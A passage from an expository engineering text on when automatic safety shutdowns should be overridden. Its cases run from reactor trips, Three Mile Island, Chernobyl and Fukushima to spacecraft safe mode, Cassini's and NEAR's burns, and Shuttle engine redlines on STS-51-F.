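Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out when a licensee may change a plant's equipment, including some protection equipment, without prior NRC approval. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the NRC proposed in November to delete wording that had led licensees to think they could not use this route to modify a protection system or replace it with digital equipment. The comment period runs for 30 days from November 20. If the NRC adopts the change, licensees may make more of the judgements about shared software failures.

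### What a trip costs

A full trip is usually safe, but it interrupts electricity sales, and the sudden cooling strains the metal. At an illustrative price of $50 a megawatt-hour, a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity loses about $1.2 million a day. Designers of Westinghouse plants have typically allowed for about 400 trips from full power over 40 years, or ten a year. American reactors now average fewer than one unplanned trip a year, so metal fatigue is a weak reason to avoid any single trip. A stronger reason is that every trip relies on other equipment to remove the decay heat, and that equipment can fail.

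The other cost is a delay in restarting, which comes from xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it forms from the decay of iodine-135, which the splitting of uranium produces. While the reactor runs, neutrons destroy xenon nearly as fast as it forms. After a trip there are almost no neutrons left to destroy it, but the iodine goes on decaying. If $I$ and $X$ are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_X$ their decay rates, then

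$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \lambda_I I - \lambda_X X$$

Iodine-135 has a half-life of about 6.6 hours and xenon-135 of about 9.1 hours, so after a trip xenon at first forms faster than it decays. For a typical neutron flux in a large pressurised water reactor ($3 \times 10^{13}$ neutrons per square centimetre per second), the calculated xenon level peaks at about 1.9 times its starting level a little over eight hours after the trip. It returns to its starting level after about 26 hours.

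Whether the xenon peak after a trip delays a restart depends on the core's reserve reactivity, which is how much operators can still boost the chain reaction by withdrawing rods or diluting neutron absorbers in the water. They may be able to restart during the peak if the fuel is fresh, but may have to wait a day or more if it is old. Reactors with a higher neutron flux have a higher peak because they hold more iodine when they trip.

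A slower shutdown can avoid some of this. Corran and Stapleton (1974) described a computer system that shut a reactor down in close to the shortest time that would still allow it to restart on demand. The system continuously estimated how long an orderly shutdown would take from the reactor's current state and showed the operator the result. They tested it in simulation. It is an early case of automation choosing how to shut down a reactor based on what the plant would need to do afterwards, which a trip doesn't allow.

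### Cutting power without stopping

Many faults prevent a plant from running at full power but not at reduced power. For example, if one of a plant's two main feedwater pumps stops, the other can't supply enough water for full power, so the water level in the steam generators falls toward the setpoint for a reactor trip. One pump might be enough at, say, 60% power. If the plant can get down to 60% before the water level reaches the setpoint, the reactor doesn't have to trip.

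A runback reduces power at a fast preset rate. The control system partly closes the turbine's steam valves, and the control rods then move in to match the lower demand. Some Westinghouse plants also start a runback and block further rod withdrawal when the core's temperatures come within about 3% of a trip setpoint. This can correct the problem before a trip is needed, and the trip remains available if it doesn't.

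Moving rods by motor can be too slow when a plant loses its connection to the grid. Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer, developed a reactor power cutback system that drops a few preselected groups of rods under gravity, as a trip does, but leaves the rest in place. Power falls by tens of percentage points within seconds. Bypass valves send the excess steam around the turbine while slower controls settle the plant at its new power level. Korean plants derived from the same design, including the APR1400, also have the system. It is part of the plant's control equipment and separate from the protection system, which will still trip the reactor if the pressure or any other reading crosses its limit.

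German designers went further and added limitation systems, a layer between the controls and the protection system, to their later pressurised water reactors. The systems had several redundant channels, like a protection system, but acted earlier and more gently. If one of the four main coolant pumps stopped, for example, a limitation system reduced reactor power to a level the other three could support. Other limitation systems kept pressure, water inventory and rod positions within the range the accident analysis had assumed as its starting point. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, so new experience with these systems has to come from other countries.

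The size of the equipment affects how well this layering works. Di Gennaro and Castillo point out that the EPR's larger pressurizer makes pressure changes smoother and trips less likely, and lets designers set the limits for pressure and water level further apart. Each countermeasure then has longer to work before a stronger one starts. Larger steam generators have a similar effect. After a total loss of feedwater, the EPR's steam generators take well over 30 minutes to boil dry, which gives operators enough time to act even under the British 30-minute rule. Designers can therefore sometimes reduce the number of overrides by using larger components instead of more complex control logic.

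A partial power reduction keeps the plant running with a fault that may have been misdiagnosed, and dropping only some of the rods makes the power uneven across the core. Xenon also builds up after a cut to half power, though less than after a trip, because the remaining neutrons still destroy some of it. These drawbacks are usually acceptable when equipment can reliably recognise the fault, such as a stopped pump. A trip is nearly always better for an unexplained reading, because it depends much less on knowing what went wrong.

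### When the trip itself fails

An anticipated transient without scram is a fault that should have tripped the reactor but didn't. In this situation, operators' emergency instructions may include blocking an automatic action that would normally save the core.

The main example comes from boiling-water reactors, which have an automatic depressurisation system that opens relief valves when the water level in the reactor stays too low. Lowering the pressure lets powerful low-pressure pumps refill the vessel, which is what the plant needs after a successful trip.

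Automatic depressurisation can be dangerous after a failed trip. Operators first cut power by deliberately letting the water level fall, so that less water circulates through the core and more of it turns to steam. Steam slows neutrons much less effectively than liquid water does, so the chain reaction weakens. Meanwhile, another system injects boron, a neutron absorber, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down. But the low water level also triggers automatic depressurisation. If the valves opened, the low-pressure pumps could flood the core with cold water that contained no boron. The chain reaction would strengthen again, and the flood could wash out boron already in the core.

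The emergency instructions therefore have operators inhibit the automatic depressurisation early on. (Reactor engineers call this "inhibiting", but it is a bypass in the sense used here.) If operators later have to depressurise, they first stop most of the pumps that inject water, then open the valves by hand and bring the water back slowly.

The automatic system is working as designed here, but its designers assumed that low water meant a leak or a loss of feedwater after the chain reaction had stopped. That assumption is wrong when a trip fails. Operators don't have to improvise, because the designers worked this out in advance and the condition for the override is that the rods have not gone in. A machine could check that condition as well as a person could, at least if its rod-position sensors were working.

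Written emergency procedures also set priorities for when two dangers call for opposite actions. *Emergency Response Guideline Development* (Storrick, 2007) adapts Westinghouse-style procedures to IRIS, a proposed small reactor with a supervisory controller. It has charts for six critical functions, listed here in the order of priority used in Westinghouse practice: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, maintaining a heat sink, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water. An operator who has to choose between cooling the core and protecting the vessel from sudden cooling should therefore generally cool the core.

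### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped successfully after eight seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water drained out through it.

After two minutes, low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which sent in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979). They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was high and rising. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the system would then lose its cushion of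 steam. But steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water up into the pressurizer, while the reactor as a whole was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve behind the stuck valve, and about half the core melted.

The commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during the early stages, the accident would have been relatively insignificant. It also put much of the blame on their training, confusing procedures and the control room. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back injection while a relief valve was stuck open. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for operators to be given clearer instructions, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

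The completion rule would not have prevented any of this. The injection had started properly, and the rule lets an operator deliberately return equipment to normal afterwards. The operators lacked a good test for when to do so. They relied on one reading that usually indicates how much water covers the core but did not in this case. Storrick's list of procedures includes a separate one for ending emergency injection. Procedures of this type normally serve as a permissive applied by operators, who must confirm several conditions together before they stop the pumps, including that the water is well below its boiling point, that the pressure is steady or rising and that the steam generators can remove heat.

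IRIS and similar designs reduce the need for operators to act. Storrick notes that the automatic protection would start without operator action, and that the AP1000, a larger Westinghouse reactor, requires none for 72 hours after an accident. This removes the danger of operators acting too late, but they could still turn off a system that is working, which was the problem at Three Mile Island.

### Chernobyl

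On April 26, 1986, operators at unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had blocked the trip that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. They had also disconnected the emergency core cooling system.

The first international assessment, which relied on Soviet accounts, put most of the blame on violations by the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised that view in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. INSAG-7 found that the plant's procedures had allowed some of the blocking, including that of the turbine trip, and that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome.

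Overriding the limit on control rods was less visible but mattered more. The plant's rules required the operators to shut down the reactor if the rods still in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 fully inserted rods. Xenon had built up because the reactor had spent hours at half power and then dropped almost to zero, so the operators withdrew more and more rods to keep the chain reaction going. By the time of the test, only the equivalent of about eight remained. No automatic system enforced the limit, and INSAG-7 also found that the operators had no convenient display of the figure and did not know why it was so important.

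The number of rods already in the core mattered because of a flaw in their design. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to enter the core, the graphite pushed out water at the bottom. Water absorbs neutrons in this type of reactor, so the chain reaction there briefly grew stronger. The effect was harmless when enough rods were already partly inserted, but dangerous when nearly all of them were out. At 1:23:40 a.m. someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move in, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

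It is therefore uncertain whether the blocked turbine trip would have saved the plant, because it would have inserted the same rods only about half a minute earlier, from much the same positions. The clearer lesson is that a controller that delays a required shutdown has to establish that the shutdown will still work later. At Chernobyl the operators put off a required shutdown, and each additional rod they withdrew made the eventual trip more dangerous. An automatic trip set at 15 rods might have shut the reactor down while it was still safe to do so.

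### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

When an earthquake struck Japan at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, the boiling-water reactor in unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi tripped as designed. Six minutes later, two isolation condensers started automatically. These large tanks of water cool steam from the reactor and return it as liquid without pumps, as long as the valves in their pipes are open.

The condensers cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators closed valves to stop them after about eleven minutes. The plant's procedures limited cooling to 55 °C an hour to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. The operators then used one condenser, opening and closing a valve to stay within the limit. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the accident, chaired by Yotaro Hatamura, accepted this as a reasonable use of the procedure. Operators told a separate commission, set up by Japan's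 parliament, that they had also wanted to check whether a leak explained the rapid fall in pressure.

The valve happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived at about 3:35 p.m. and flooded the plant's electrical equipment. The loss of power then triggered a second override, this one automatic. The condensers had circuits to detect a broken pipe, which would let radioactive steam escape from the containment. Designers had made these circuits fail-safe, so when they lost power, they sent the signal to close the isolation valves, as they would for a broken pipe. The operators had no working indicators of the valves' positions. The Investigation Committee concluded that the condensers did almost nothing after the tsunami, although managers at the site believed for hours that they were working. The core started to melt that evening.

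Both overrides were reasonable when introduced. The cooldown limit protects a vessel that has to last for decades, and at 3:03 p.m. the operators had plenty of electricity and no reason to expect to lose it. The isolation circuit protects people outside from a leak. Both gave the wrong result once the main danger was a core with no cooling. Leaving the condensers running might not have saved the core, because the isolation circuit might still have closed the valves, depending on the order in which the power supplies failed.

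A controller could have set aside the cooldown limit and kept both condensers on while it still had power, but only if it received a warning of a large tsunami and had a rule that ranked core cooling above stress on the vessel. Unit 1's operators could also have used the warning that the weather agency issued within minutes of the earthquake, but the wave heights first forecast were well below the height of the wave that arrived.

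## Spacecraft safe mode and the manoeuvres that suspend it

A spacecraft's closest equivalent to a reactor trip is an automatic switch to safe mode. Both are fixed responses to a measured danger, and designers must decide in advance when to block them. A probe braking into orbit around another planet has to block safe mode at one of the riskiest moments of its flight.

### From a bad reading to safe mode

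Fault protection starts with monitors, which compare readings with limits. Bajwa, in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, recommends at least two sets of limits, yellow and red, for quantities such as tank pressure, temperature and voltage. Many monitors repeat a reading before they respond, and their persistence count is how many bad readings in a row they need. With a count of $n$ and a reading every $\Delta t$ seconds, a monitor ignores disturbances shorter than about

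$$t_{\text{ignored}} \approx n\,\Delta t$$

and responds to a real fault later by about the same amount. If it takes a reading every second and needs five bad ones, it will ignore a three-second dip in voltage but let a real short circuit continue for about five seconds. NASA's Kepler space telescope entered safe mode several times because of sensor noise, the kind of false stop that a higher count or wider limits can prevent.

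Fault protection responds to problems in tiers. For a very unlikely or minor fault, the right response may be to do nothing. At the next tier, the spacecraft records the problem in the data it sends to Earth, or alerts its operators. Above that, it tries a repair, such as restarting a computer or switching to a spare. In March 2007, the main computer on Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter twice failed to send the regular signal that showed it was working. After the first failure, fault protection restarted the computer. After the second, it switched to the backup, which takes tens of seconds to start.

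Safe mode comes next. NASA's *Fault Protection*, a guide to design practice, gives it three aims: to put the hardware in a safe state, to keep receiving commands and, with some exceptions, to keep sending data. The software ends the stored sequence, the list of commands the spacecraft was working through, and cuts power to non-essential equipment. It then turns the spacecraft to face the Sun or the Earth, switches to a slow radio link and waits. When Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, entered safe mode in October 2016, it turned off its instruments and a few other components and checked that its solar panels faced the Sun, according to JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby*. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions.)

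Most spacecraft also have a separate response to low voltage. If the voltage stays below a set value for a set time, the hardware cuts all non-essential loads at once but keeps critical computer memories powered. As with the Shuttle's powerdown lists, somebody has to decide beforehand which equipment is essential.

### What recovery costs

A spacecraft in safe mode is usually stable but does little useful work. Engineers need time to find out what went wrong, and the radio link can be very slow. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes how, in February 2009, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter sent data at only 40 bits a second until controllers raised the rate more than 10,000-fold. A one-megabyte record of the fault would take more than two days to arrive at the slower rate and 20 seconds or less at the faster one.

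Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 spacecraft. The curve that they fitted to the gaps between entries implies an average of about 245 days. For recovery times, they preferred a mixture of two curves. With their values, the probability that a spacecraft has still not recovered after $t$ hours is

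$$R(t) = 0.051\,e^{-(t/220.7)^{15.6}} + 0.949\,e^{-(t/51.6)^{1.29}}$$

The formula's second term covers ordinary recoveries, and its first covers the roughly 5% that take around nine days. According to the formula, half of all recoveries take less than about 41 hours, three-quarters finish within 72 hours and about 6% last more than a week. Juno's recovery in 2016 was one of the slower ones. The spacecraft entered safe mode on October 18 and left on October 24, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver*.

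A delay of two or three days is usually worth accepting to protect a spacecraft that nobody can repair. Juno has survived repeated trips through Jupiter's radiation belts partly because it can stop its planned activities and wait. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports that the spacecraft entered safe mode twice around a single close pass in April 2025, probably because of radiation, and had entered it unexpectedly only four times since reaching Jupiter in 2016.

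### Manoeuvres that cannot wait

Waiting is much riskier during a critical sequence. A probe arriving at a planet is moving fast enough to leave again. If its engine doesn't slow it enough while it is close, the planet's gravity bends its path and it flies on around the Sun. Waiting is even less of an option for a lander, which will reach the ground within minutes of entering the atmosphere whatever its software does.

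A spacecraft that enters safe mode during a fast flyby may be unharmed, but its instruments miss the target. Juno lost most of the science from its October 2016 pass this way, but could try again on the next orbit. New Horizons had only one chance at Pluto. It entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its closest approach, and the team restored normal operations a week before the flyby. If the same fault had occurred on the day of the flyby, the mission could have lost its main results.

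As in the earlier Mars example, signals took too long for controllers on Earth to step in during Juno's orbit insertion in July 2016. The manoeuvre required a 35-minute burn, and JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick into Planned Autopilot* (2016) put the one-way signal delay a few days earlier at almost 48 minutes. Once Juno was in orbit, firing the same engine was less critical. That October, mission managers postponed a burn that would have shortened its orbital period from 53.4 to 14 days, because two valves were not working properly.

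The right response to a fault can also change within a single manoeuvre. Schulte and Spencer (2017), in *State Machine Fault Protection for Autonomous Proximity Operations*, studied a concept for a Mars orbiter that would catch a container of rock samples. From 50 metres to about 20 metres away, a period of 30 to 45 minutes, the orbiter could stop thrusting and drift harmlessly past the container. Over the next five minutes or so, as it closed to 5 metres, it would have to fire its thrusters to get away, because stopping them would cause a collision. In the last two minutes, contact would be unavoidable, and the orbiter would either catch the container or hit it.

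The proposed software would track these zones and select its response accordingly. To do so, it would need both the time to criticality and a prediction of where the spacecraft will go if the software does nothing.

### How Cassini's override worked

Engineers wrote such an override in advance for Cassini's arrival at Saturn on June 30, 2004. Harwood (2004), in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation*, reports that the main engine had to fire for 96.4 minutes to reach the planned orbit, and for at least 85 minutes to reach any usable one. The arrival was one of only three critical sequences in Cassini's mission, along with its launch and the relay of data from the Huygens probe as it landed on Saturn's moon Titan.

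The engineers changed the normal responses as follows:

| | Normal flight | Orbit insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors on the radio and main computer | On | Off during the burn |
| Monitors on pointing and engine thrust | On | On |
| Response to a serious fault | End the sequence, enter safe mode and wait for Earth | Pause, correct the fault, return to the last marked point and continue |
| If the main engine stops | Leave it off | Start the second engine about 10 minutes later |

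Designers could leave the main computer unmonitored because a separate computer controlled the spacecraft's orientation and could finish the burn on its own. The remaining monitors could still stop the engine if it pointed the wrong way or produced too much or too little thrust. Under the override, once a repair had been made after a stop, the software would return to the latest point that designers had marked in the sequence, resend the commands needed to set up the spacecraft, and continue.

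Restarting the first engine would have required at least two hours for it to cool. Switching to the second would have reduced the delay to about ten minutes, so one interruption would have extended the manoeuvre to about 106 minutes. Cassini could reach some kind of orbit if it completed the braking within a seven-hour window, but recovering from safe mode would have taken at least 48 hours.

Engineers loaded their last command several days before the burn, according to Spaceflight Now. They had also run the sequence many times on a simulator, making simulated components fail to see how it would respond. The critical sequence was due to end about nine minutes after the burn, once the spacecraft had turned back towards Earth and closed its protective engine cover.

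In the event, the engine fired for about 95 minutes and put Cassini into orbit, according to CBS News' *Home Run For Cassini*.

At an average of one safe-mode entry every 245 days, the chance of a safe-mode entry unrelated to the burn during its 96 minutes is about 1 in 3,700. The true risk of interruption was probably higher, since a burn shakes the spacecraft and relies on valves, pumps or pressure regulators that are idle most of the time. A leaking regulator had already forced Cassini's engineers to redesign part of its fault protection after launch. The override also couldn't cover every failure, and Bajwa lists some that the designers had accepted without a backup, including an explosion in the main engine's combustion chamber.

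### NEAR Shoemaker's aborted burn

Five and a half years before Cassini's arrival, an oversensitive monitor shut down the main engine of the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR, later renamed NEAR Shoemaker) a fraction of a second into a planned 15-minute burn. The spacecraft was 238,000 km from the asteroid Eros on that day, December 20, 1998, and the burn was the first and largest of four that would bring it into orbit.

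The investigation report *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) traces the burn's shutdown to a limit on sideways acceleration. A strong sideways push would have meant the thrust was out of control. The monitor averaged four readings taken a hundredth of a second apart and stopped the burn if the average exceeded 0.10 m/s². The ordinary jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15 m/s².

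A similar jolt had appeared in data from the engine's only previous firing in flight, in July 1997, but the team hadn't recognised its importance. Averaging over 40 milliseconds was not enough to smooth out the jolt. The investigators concluded that during ignition the software should have ignored the accelerometers, or at least used a higher limit or more filtering.

Stopping the burn need not have done much harm. Eros has very weak gravity, so NEAR had to match the asteroid's speed but did not have to brake at one particular moment. Controllers had loaded a backup burn for the next day. The commands that ran after the engine stopped did more damage.

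Those commands should have switched control of the spacecraft's orientation from its thrusters to its reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by changing their own spin, but somebody had left out the command to do this. The version used in 1997 had included that command, and the investigators could not find out when or why this had changed.

| Time after the abort | Event |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Thrusters start turning NEAR 19° towards the Sun |
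| 24 seconds | The abort commands cut power to the thrusters. The wheels take over but can't stop the turn in time, and NEAR swings past the Sun |
| 37 seconds | Earth loses the signal |
| About 5 minutes | The solar panels are still not facing the Sun, so the software drops to a lower safe mode |
| 38 minutes | Thrusters fire for 285 seconds to remove the excess spin |
| 43 minutes | A second firing begins and runs past its 300-second limit, so the software switches to a backup control unit |
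| 59 minutes | Low voltage turns off the data recorder |
| About 8.5 hours | The last of 15 such firings begins |
| 27 hours | Earth regains the signal |

The missing command also explains the second firing. After the first, the thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds, and the software used them to turn NEAR back towards the Sun. That added more spin, which the thrusters then had to remove. In a separate error, the software had recorded a wheel at its top speed as stationary, which delayed the first firing by seven minutes.

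NEAR lost 29 kg of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 m/s, but its speed changed by only about 12 m/s because it was tumbling and the thrusts mostly cancelled out. It flew past Eros on December 23 and took more than 1,000 pictures. A 24-minute burn on January 3 put it back on course, though by then it was almost a million kilometres from the asteroid, according to Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar in *NEAR Mission Design*. It reached Eros on February 14, 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for its original mission but little or no margin.

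The team had tested the burn on a simulator with copies of the flight computers, but had not tested an abort. When the investigators tested one, the bad commands caused trouble every time. They thought that with correct commands NEAR could probably have used one of its backup burns and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. The limit was a mistake, but testing what happened after a false abort would have avoided most of the year's delay.

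### When NEAR should have stopped

The missing command explains only about the first 47 minutes. Switching to the backup control unit restored the correct settings. In simulations the spacecraft settled down soon after the switch, but the real one kept firing its thrusters. The investigators ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but they never fully explained why the firing continued.

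At first, a rule interrupted the firings every 300 seconds by switching between the two control units. After five switches, the rule reached its limit and no longer cut off long firings. Eight more firings followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds, and most of the fuel was probably lost during this period. NEAR's gyroscopes had entered a coarse, noisy mode meant for fast spins, which probably made the software overestimate how much spin remained and wrongly continue the firings.

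A limit on total fuel might have helped more than a limit on each firing. The firings lasted an estimated total of 7,910 seconds, so NEAR used about 3.7 grams of fuel a second. A 5 kg limit would have stopped them after about 23 minutes of firing. The limit could also have left the spacecraft spinning with its panels away from the Sun and its battery running down, so designers would have had to test that outcome.

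NEAR's engineers knew of a precedent from May 1994, when a software fault on Clementine, an American lunar probe, kept thrusters firing for about 11 minutes and used up their fuel. Later that month, an engineer at the laboratory that built NEAR wrote a memo on what NEAR could learn from the failure. NEAR did have a rule against excessive thruster use. Hoffman and colleagues found that the rule worked exactly as designed, but they called the design clearly flawed because it didn't prevent the kind of fuel loss it was meant to prevent.

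For its later burns, the team lowered the limit on excess spin from 6 to 4 newton-metre-seconds. At that limit, the thrusters would fire without first warming up for 30 minutes. The team restored the old value afterwards. An override can therefore tighten a limit as well as loosen it, as long as someone restores the original value.

### Reactors in space

On a spacecraft powered by a reactor, an electrical fault outside the reactor can shut it down. SNAP-10A, the first American reactor in orbit, was launched on April 3, 1965 and produced about 500 watts of electricity. Pieces of beryllium around its core reflected escaping neutrons back into the fuel, and ejecting the pieces would end the chain reaction.

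SNAP-10A shut down on May 16, after running for 43 days of a planned year. Investigators blamed a voltage regulator in the spacecraft's electrical equipment, outside the reactor. Its failure most likely produced a false command that ejected the reflectors, and nobody could put them back. A similar reactor on the ground ran for more than 10,000 hours, so the false command probably prevented most of the planned year of operation.

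An irreversible shutdown made sense for SNAP-10A, a small reactor with no crew. Its orbit was high enough to last for thousands of years, so even a dead reactor posed little immediate danger to people below. Soviet reactor satellites flew much lower and had to lift their reactors into higher orbits at the end of their missions. Controllers lost contact with one of them, Cosmos 1900, in 1988. An automatic backup system later separated its reactor and boosted it to a higher orbit before the satellite could fall to Earth, which was more important for the public than turning the reactor off.

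Crews may depend on future reactors. In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, to be ready for launch by 2030. The directive set no rules for when the reactor should trip. NASA and the US Department of Energy reaffirmed the 2030 goal in January 2026. NASA had earlier planned a 40-kilowatt reactor that would run for ten years without human intervention.

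NASA's *HR-39*, a general rule for crewed spacecraft, requires systems to perform functions without help from Earth if losing those functions would be catastrophic. Under its guidance, designers should also consider a crew that is absent or incapacitated. The rule doesn't mention reactors, but if a lunar base could not survive without its reactor, an automatic trip would protect the reactor while causing the loss of power that the rule is meant to prevent. The designers would need another source of power, a second reactor, or a way to reduce power without shutting the reactor down.

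Batteries could cover a short shutdown. If a base needed 5 kilowatts to keep its crew alive and its batteries stored 150 watt-hours per kilogram, a day's supply would weigh 800 kg, and enough for a full lunar night of about 354 hours would weigh nearly 12 tonnes. The smaller battery would give people a day to diagnose a false trip and restart the reactor, if the trip was reversible, unlike SNAP-10A's. It couldn't power the base through a full lunar night if the reactor stayed off and the base had no other power source.

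Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) found in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* that many faults become less critical while a spacecraft is empty. A lunar reactor could reasonably have different trip rules for empty and occupied bases, with a check that the software is using the right set.

Some reactors can reduce power without any controller. In March 2018 NASA and the Department of Energy tested a small space reactor called KRUSTY in Nevada, including a 28-hour run at temperature and power. When the team reduced the heat taken from the core, the fuel warmed and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction slowed. If a generator fails, a reactor of this kind can make less heat without a trip. Operators would still need a way to stop it completely, for instance before astronauts came close to repair it.

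In March 2026 NASA announced SR-1 Freedom, an uncrewed spacecraft that would launch towards Mars by the end of 2028 and use a reactor to power its electric engines. Electric engines push gently for weeks or months at a time, so a two-day shutdown would usually lose some thrust that the mission could make up later. Planners can include a margin for such stops, as Pujari and colleagues point out for solar-powered electric engines.

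A nuclear thermal rocket, which heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it through a nozzle, produces high thrust in a short burn. NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to test one in orbit, but their DRACO project was cancelled in 2025. If such an engine tripped while braking a crew into orbit around Mars, the crew could fly past the planet, as Cassini could have flown past Saturn. Restarting the engine quickly might be the only way to save them. Even if it stayed off, hydrogen would have to keep flowing for a while to carry away the decay heat.

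## Engine shutdown, crew escape and flight termination during launch

A crewed launch puts people at risk both in the rocket and on the ground, whereas Cassini and NEAR had no crew and no people living beneath them. Three automatic systems can end a crewed launch early. Engine cut-off stops an engine that seems about to fail. Crew escape carries the capsule away from the rocket. Flight termination destroys the rocket or shuts off its engines before it can reach a populated area.

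The engine shutdown, crew escape and flight termination systems each have their own sensors and rules, and they can work against one another. Stopping a damaged engine may prevent an explosion, but the remaining engines may be too weak to reach orbit. Destroying a rocket that is heading for a town protects the town but can kill a crew that hasn't escaped yet.

| | Engine cut-off | Crew escape | Flight termination |
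|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperatures and pressures inside the engine | Thrust, steering and rotation of the rocket, or a command from the crew or the ground | Position, speed and predicted impact point |
| Logic | Enough working sensors stay past a limit | Any one of a list of conditions, such as loss of thrust or control | The impact point crosses a line on the map, or the flight breaks another preset rule |
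| Output | The engine's valves close | Motors carry the capsule away, and parachutes bring it down | Engines stop, and explosive charges split the tanks or booster casings |
| What can hold it off | An inhibit set by software or the crew | Arming conditions, such as confirmation that the rocket has lifted off | Safety officers, the preset rules, or a delay for crew escape |

### How an engine shuts itself down

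Stopping an engine before liftoff does little harm. On July 12, 1985, the Space Shuttle Challenger's three main engines had just ignited for flight STS-51-F when a coolant valve in one of them was slow to move from 100% to 70% open. The launch sequence stopped, and Challenger stayed on the pad, according to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985). It launched 17 days later. Shutting down one engine in flight would have removed a third of the main engines' thrust.

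Each engine had a turbine-driven pump that forced in hydrogen fuel at high pressure, and two sensors measured how hot the gas was as it left the turbine. A sensor was a very thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rose with temperature. If the gas got too hot, the engine could explode, so the engine's controller compared each reading $x$ with a shutdown limit $R$, called the redline, and a much higher "reasonableness limit" $M$:

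$$\text{response} = \begin{cases} \text{keep running} & x \le R \\ \text{vote to shut down} & R < x \le M \\ \text{ignore the sensor} & x > M \end{cases}$$

The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* gave the highest safe temperature as 1,300 °F, or about 700 °C. The reasonableness limit was 2,900 degrees Rankine, or about 1,340 °C. This limit was needed because a broken wire has a very high resistance, which registers as an impossibly high temperature.

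The controller required three bad readings in a row before it accepted a sensor's vote, and both sensors had to agree before it shut down the engine. But if it had already rejected one sensor, the other could stop the engine alone. A wire that failed slowly was also a problem, because its rising reading could stay between the two limits for several seconds, where it looked just like a reading from an overheating engine.

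### STS-51-F

Challenger lifted off at 5 p.m. on July 29, 1985, with seven people aboard. Sensor A on engine 1 began to drift two minutes later, and sensor B failed at 3 minutes 41 seconds, leaving only sensor A to protect the engine. Two minutes after that, sensor A's reading crossed the redline and the controller shut down the engine, which was working properly by every other measurement.

The following table combines the mission report with an article from the Johnson Space Center's newsletter, which Oliver (1991), in *Abort-to-Orbit*, reprinted. (The newsletter puts the failure of sensor B ten seconds earlier.)

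| Time after liftoff | Event | Automatic shutdown limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Engine 1, sensor A starts to drift | On |
| 3:41 | Engine 1, sensor B fails | On |
| 5:43 | Sensor A crosses the redline and engine 1 stops | Software inhibits them on the other two engines |
| 6:06 | Challenger starts burning off spare fuel to lose weight | Inhibited |
| About 7:00 | Challenger could now reach Europe on one engine | Crew turns them back on |
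| 8:00 to 8:10 | Challenger can no longer do so and also drop its fuel tank safely | On |
| 8:13 | Engine 3, sensor B crosses the redline | Crew inhibits them again |
| 8:16 | The same reading passes the reasonableness limit | Inhibited |
| 9:42 | The two remaining engines shut down as planned | No longer needed |

Flight controllers had 23 seconds between the engine stopping and the fuel burn. A computer on the ground recalculated the abort options every second and showed that Challenger could still reach a low orbit on two engines. The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, ordered an "abort to orbit", and the commander selected it with a dial and a button. The crew and controllers had practised a very similar failure three days earlier.

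Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had to decide whether the limits should be on. They could stop a healthy engine if a sensor failed, but without them a real fault could make an engine explode. The software had inhibited the limits just after engine 1 stopped, because losing another engine then might have put Challenger in the Atlantic. From about seven minutes into the flight, one engine would have been enough to reach a runway in Europe. The crew could now survive a second false shutdown but not an explosion, so Howard had them turn the limits back on.

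That changed again a minute later. According to Oliver, Challenger could no longer lose another engine and still drop its empty fuel tank in a safe place. Brian Perry, a flight dynamics officer, said afterwards that there was always somewhere acceptable to land and the problem was where the tank would go. So the second inhibit was partly for the benefit of people on the ground.

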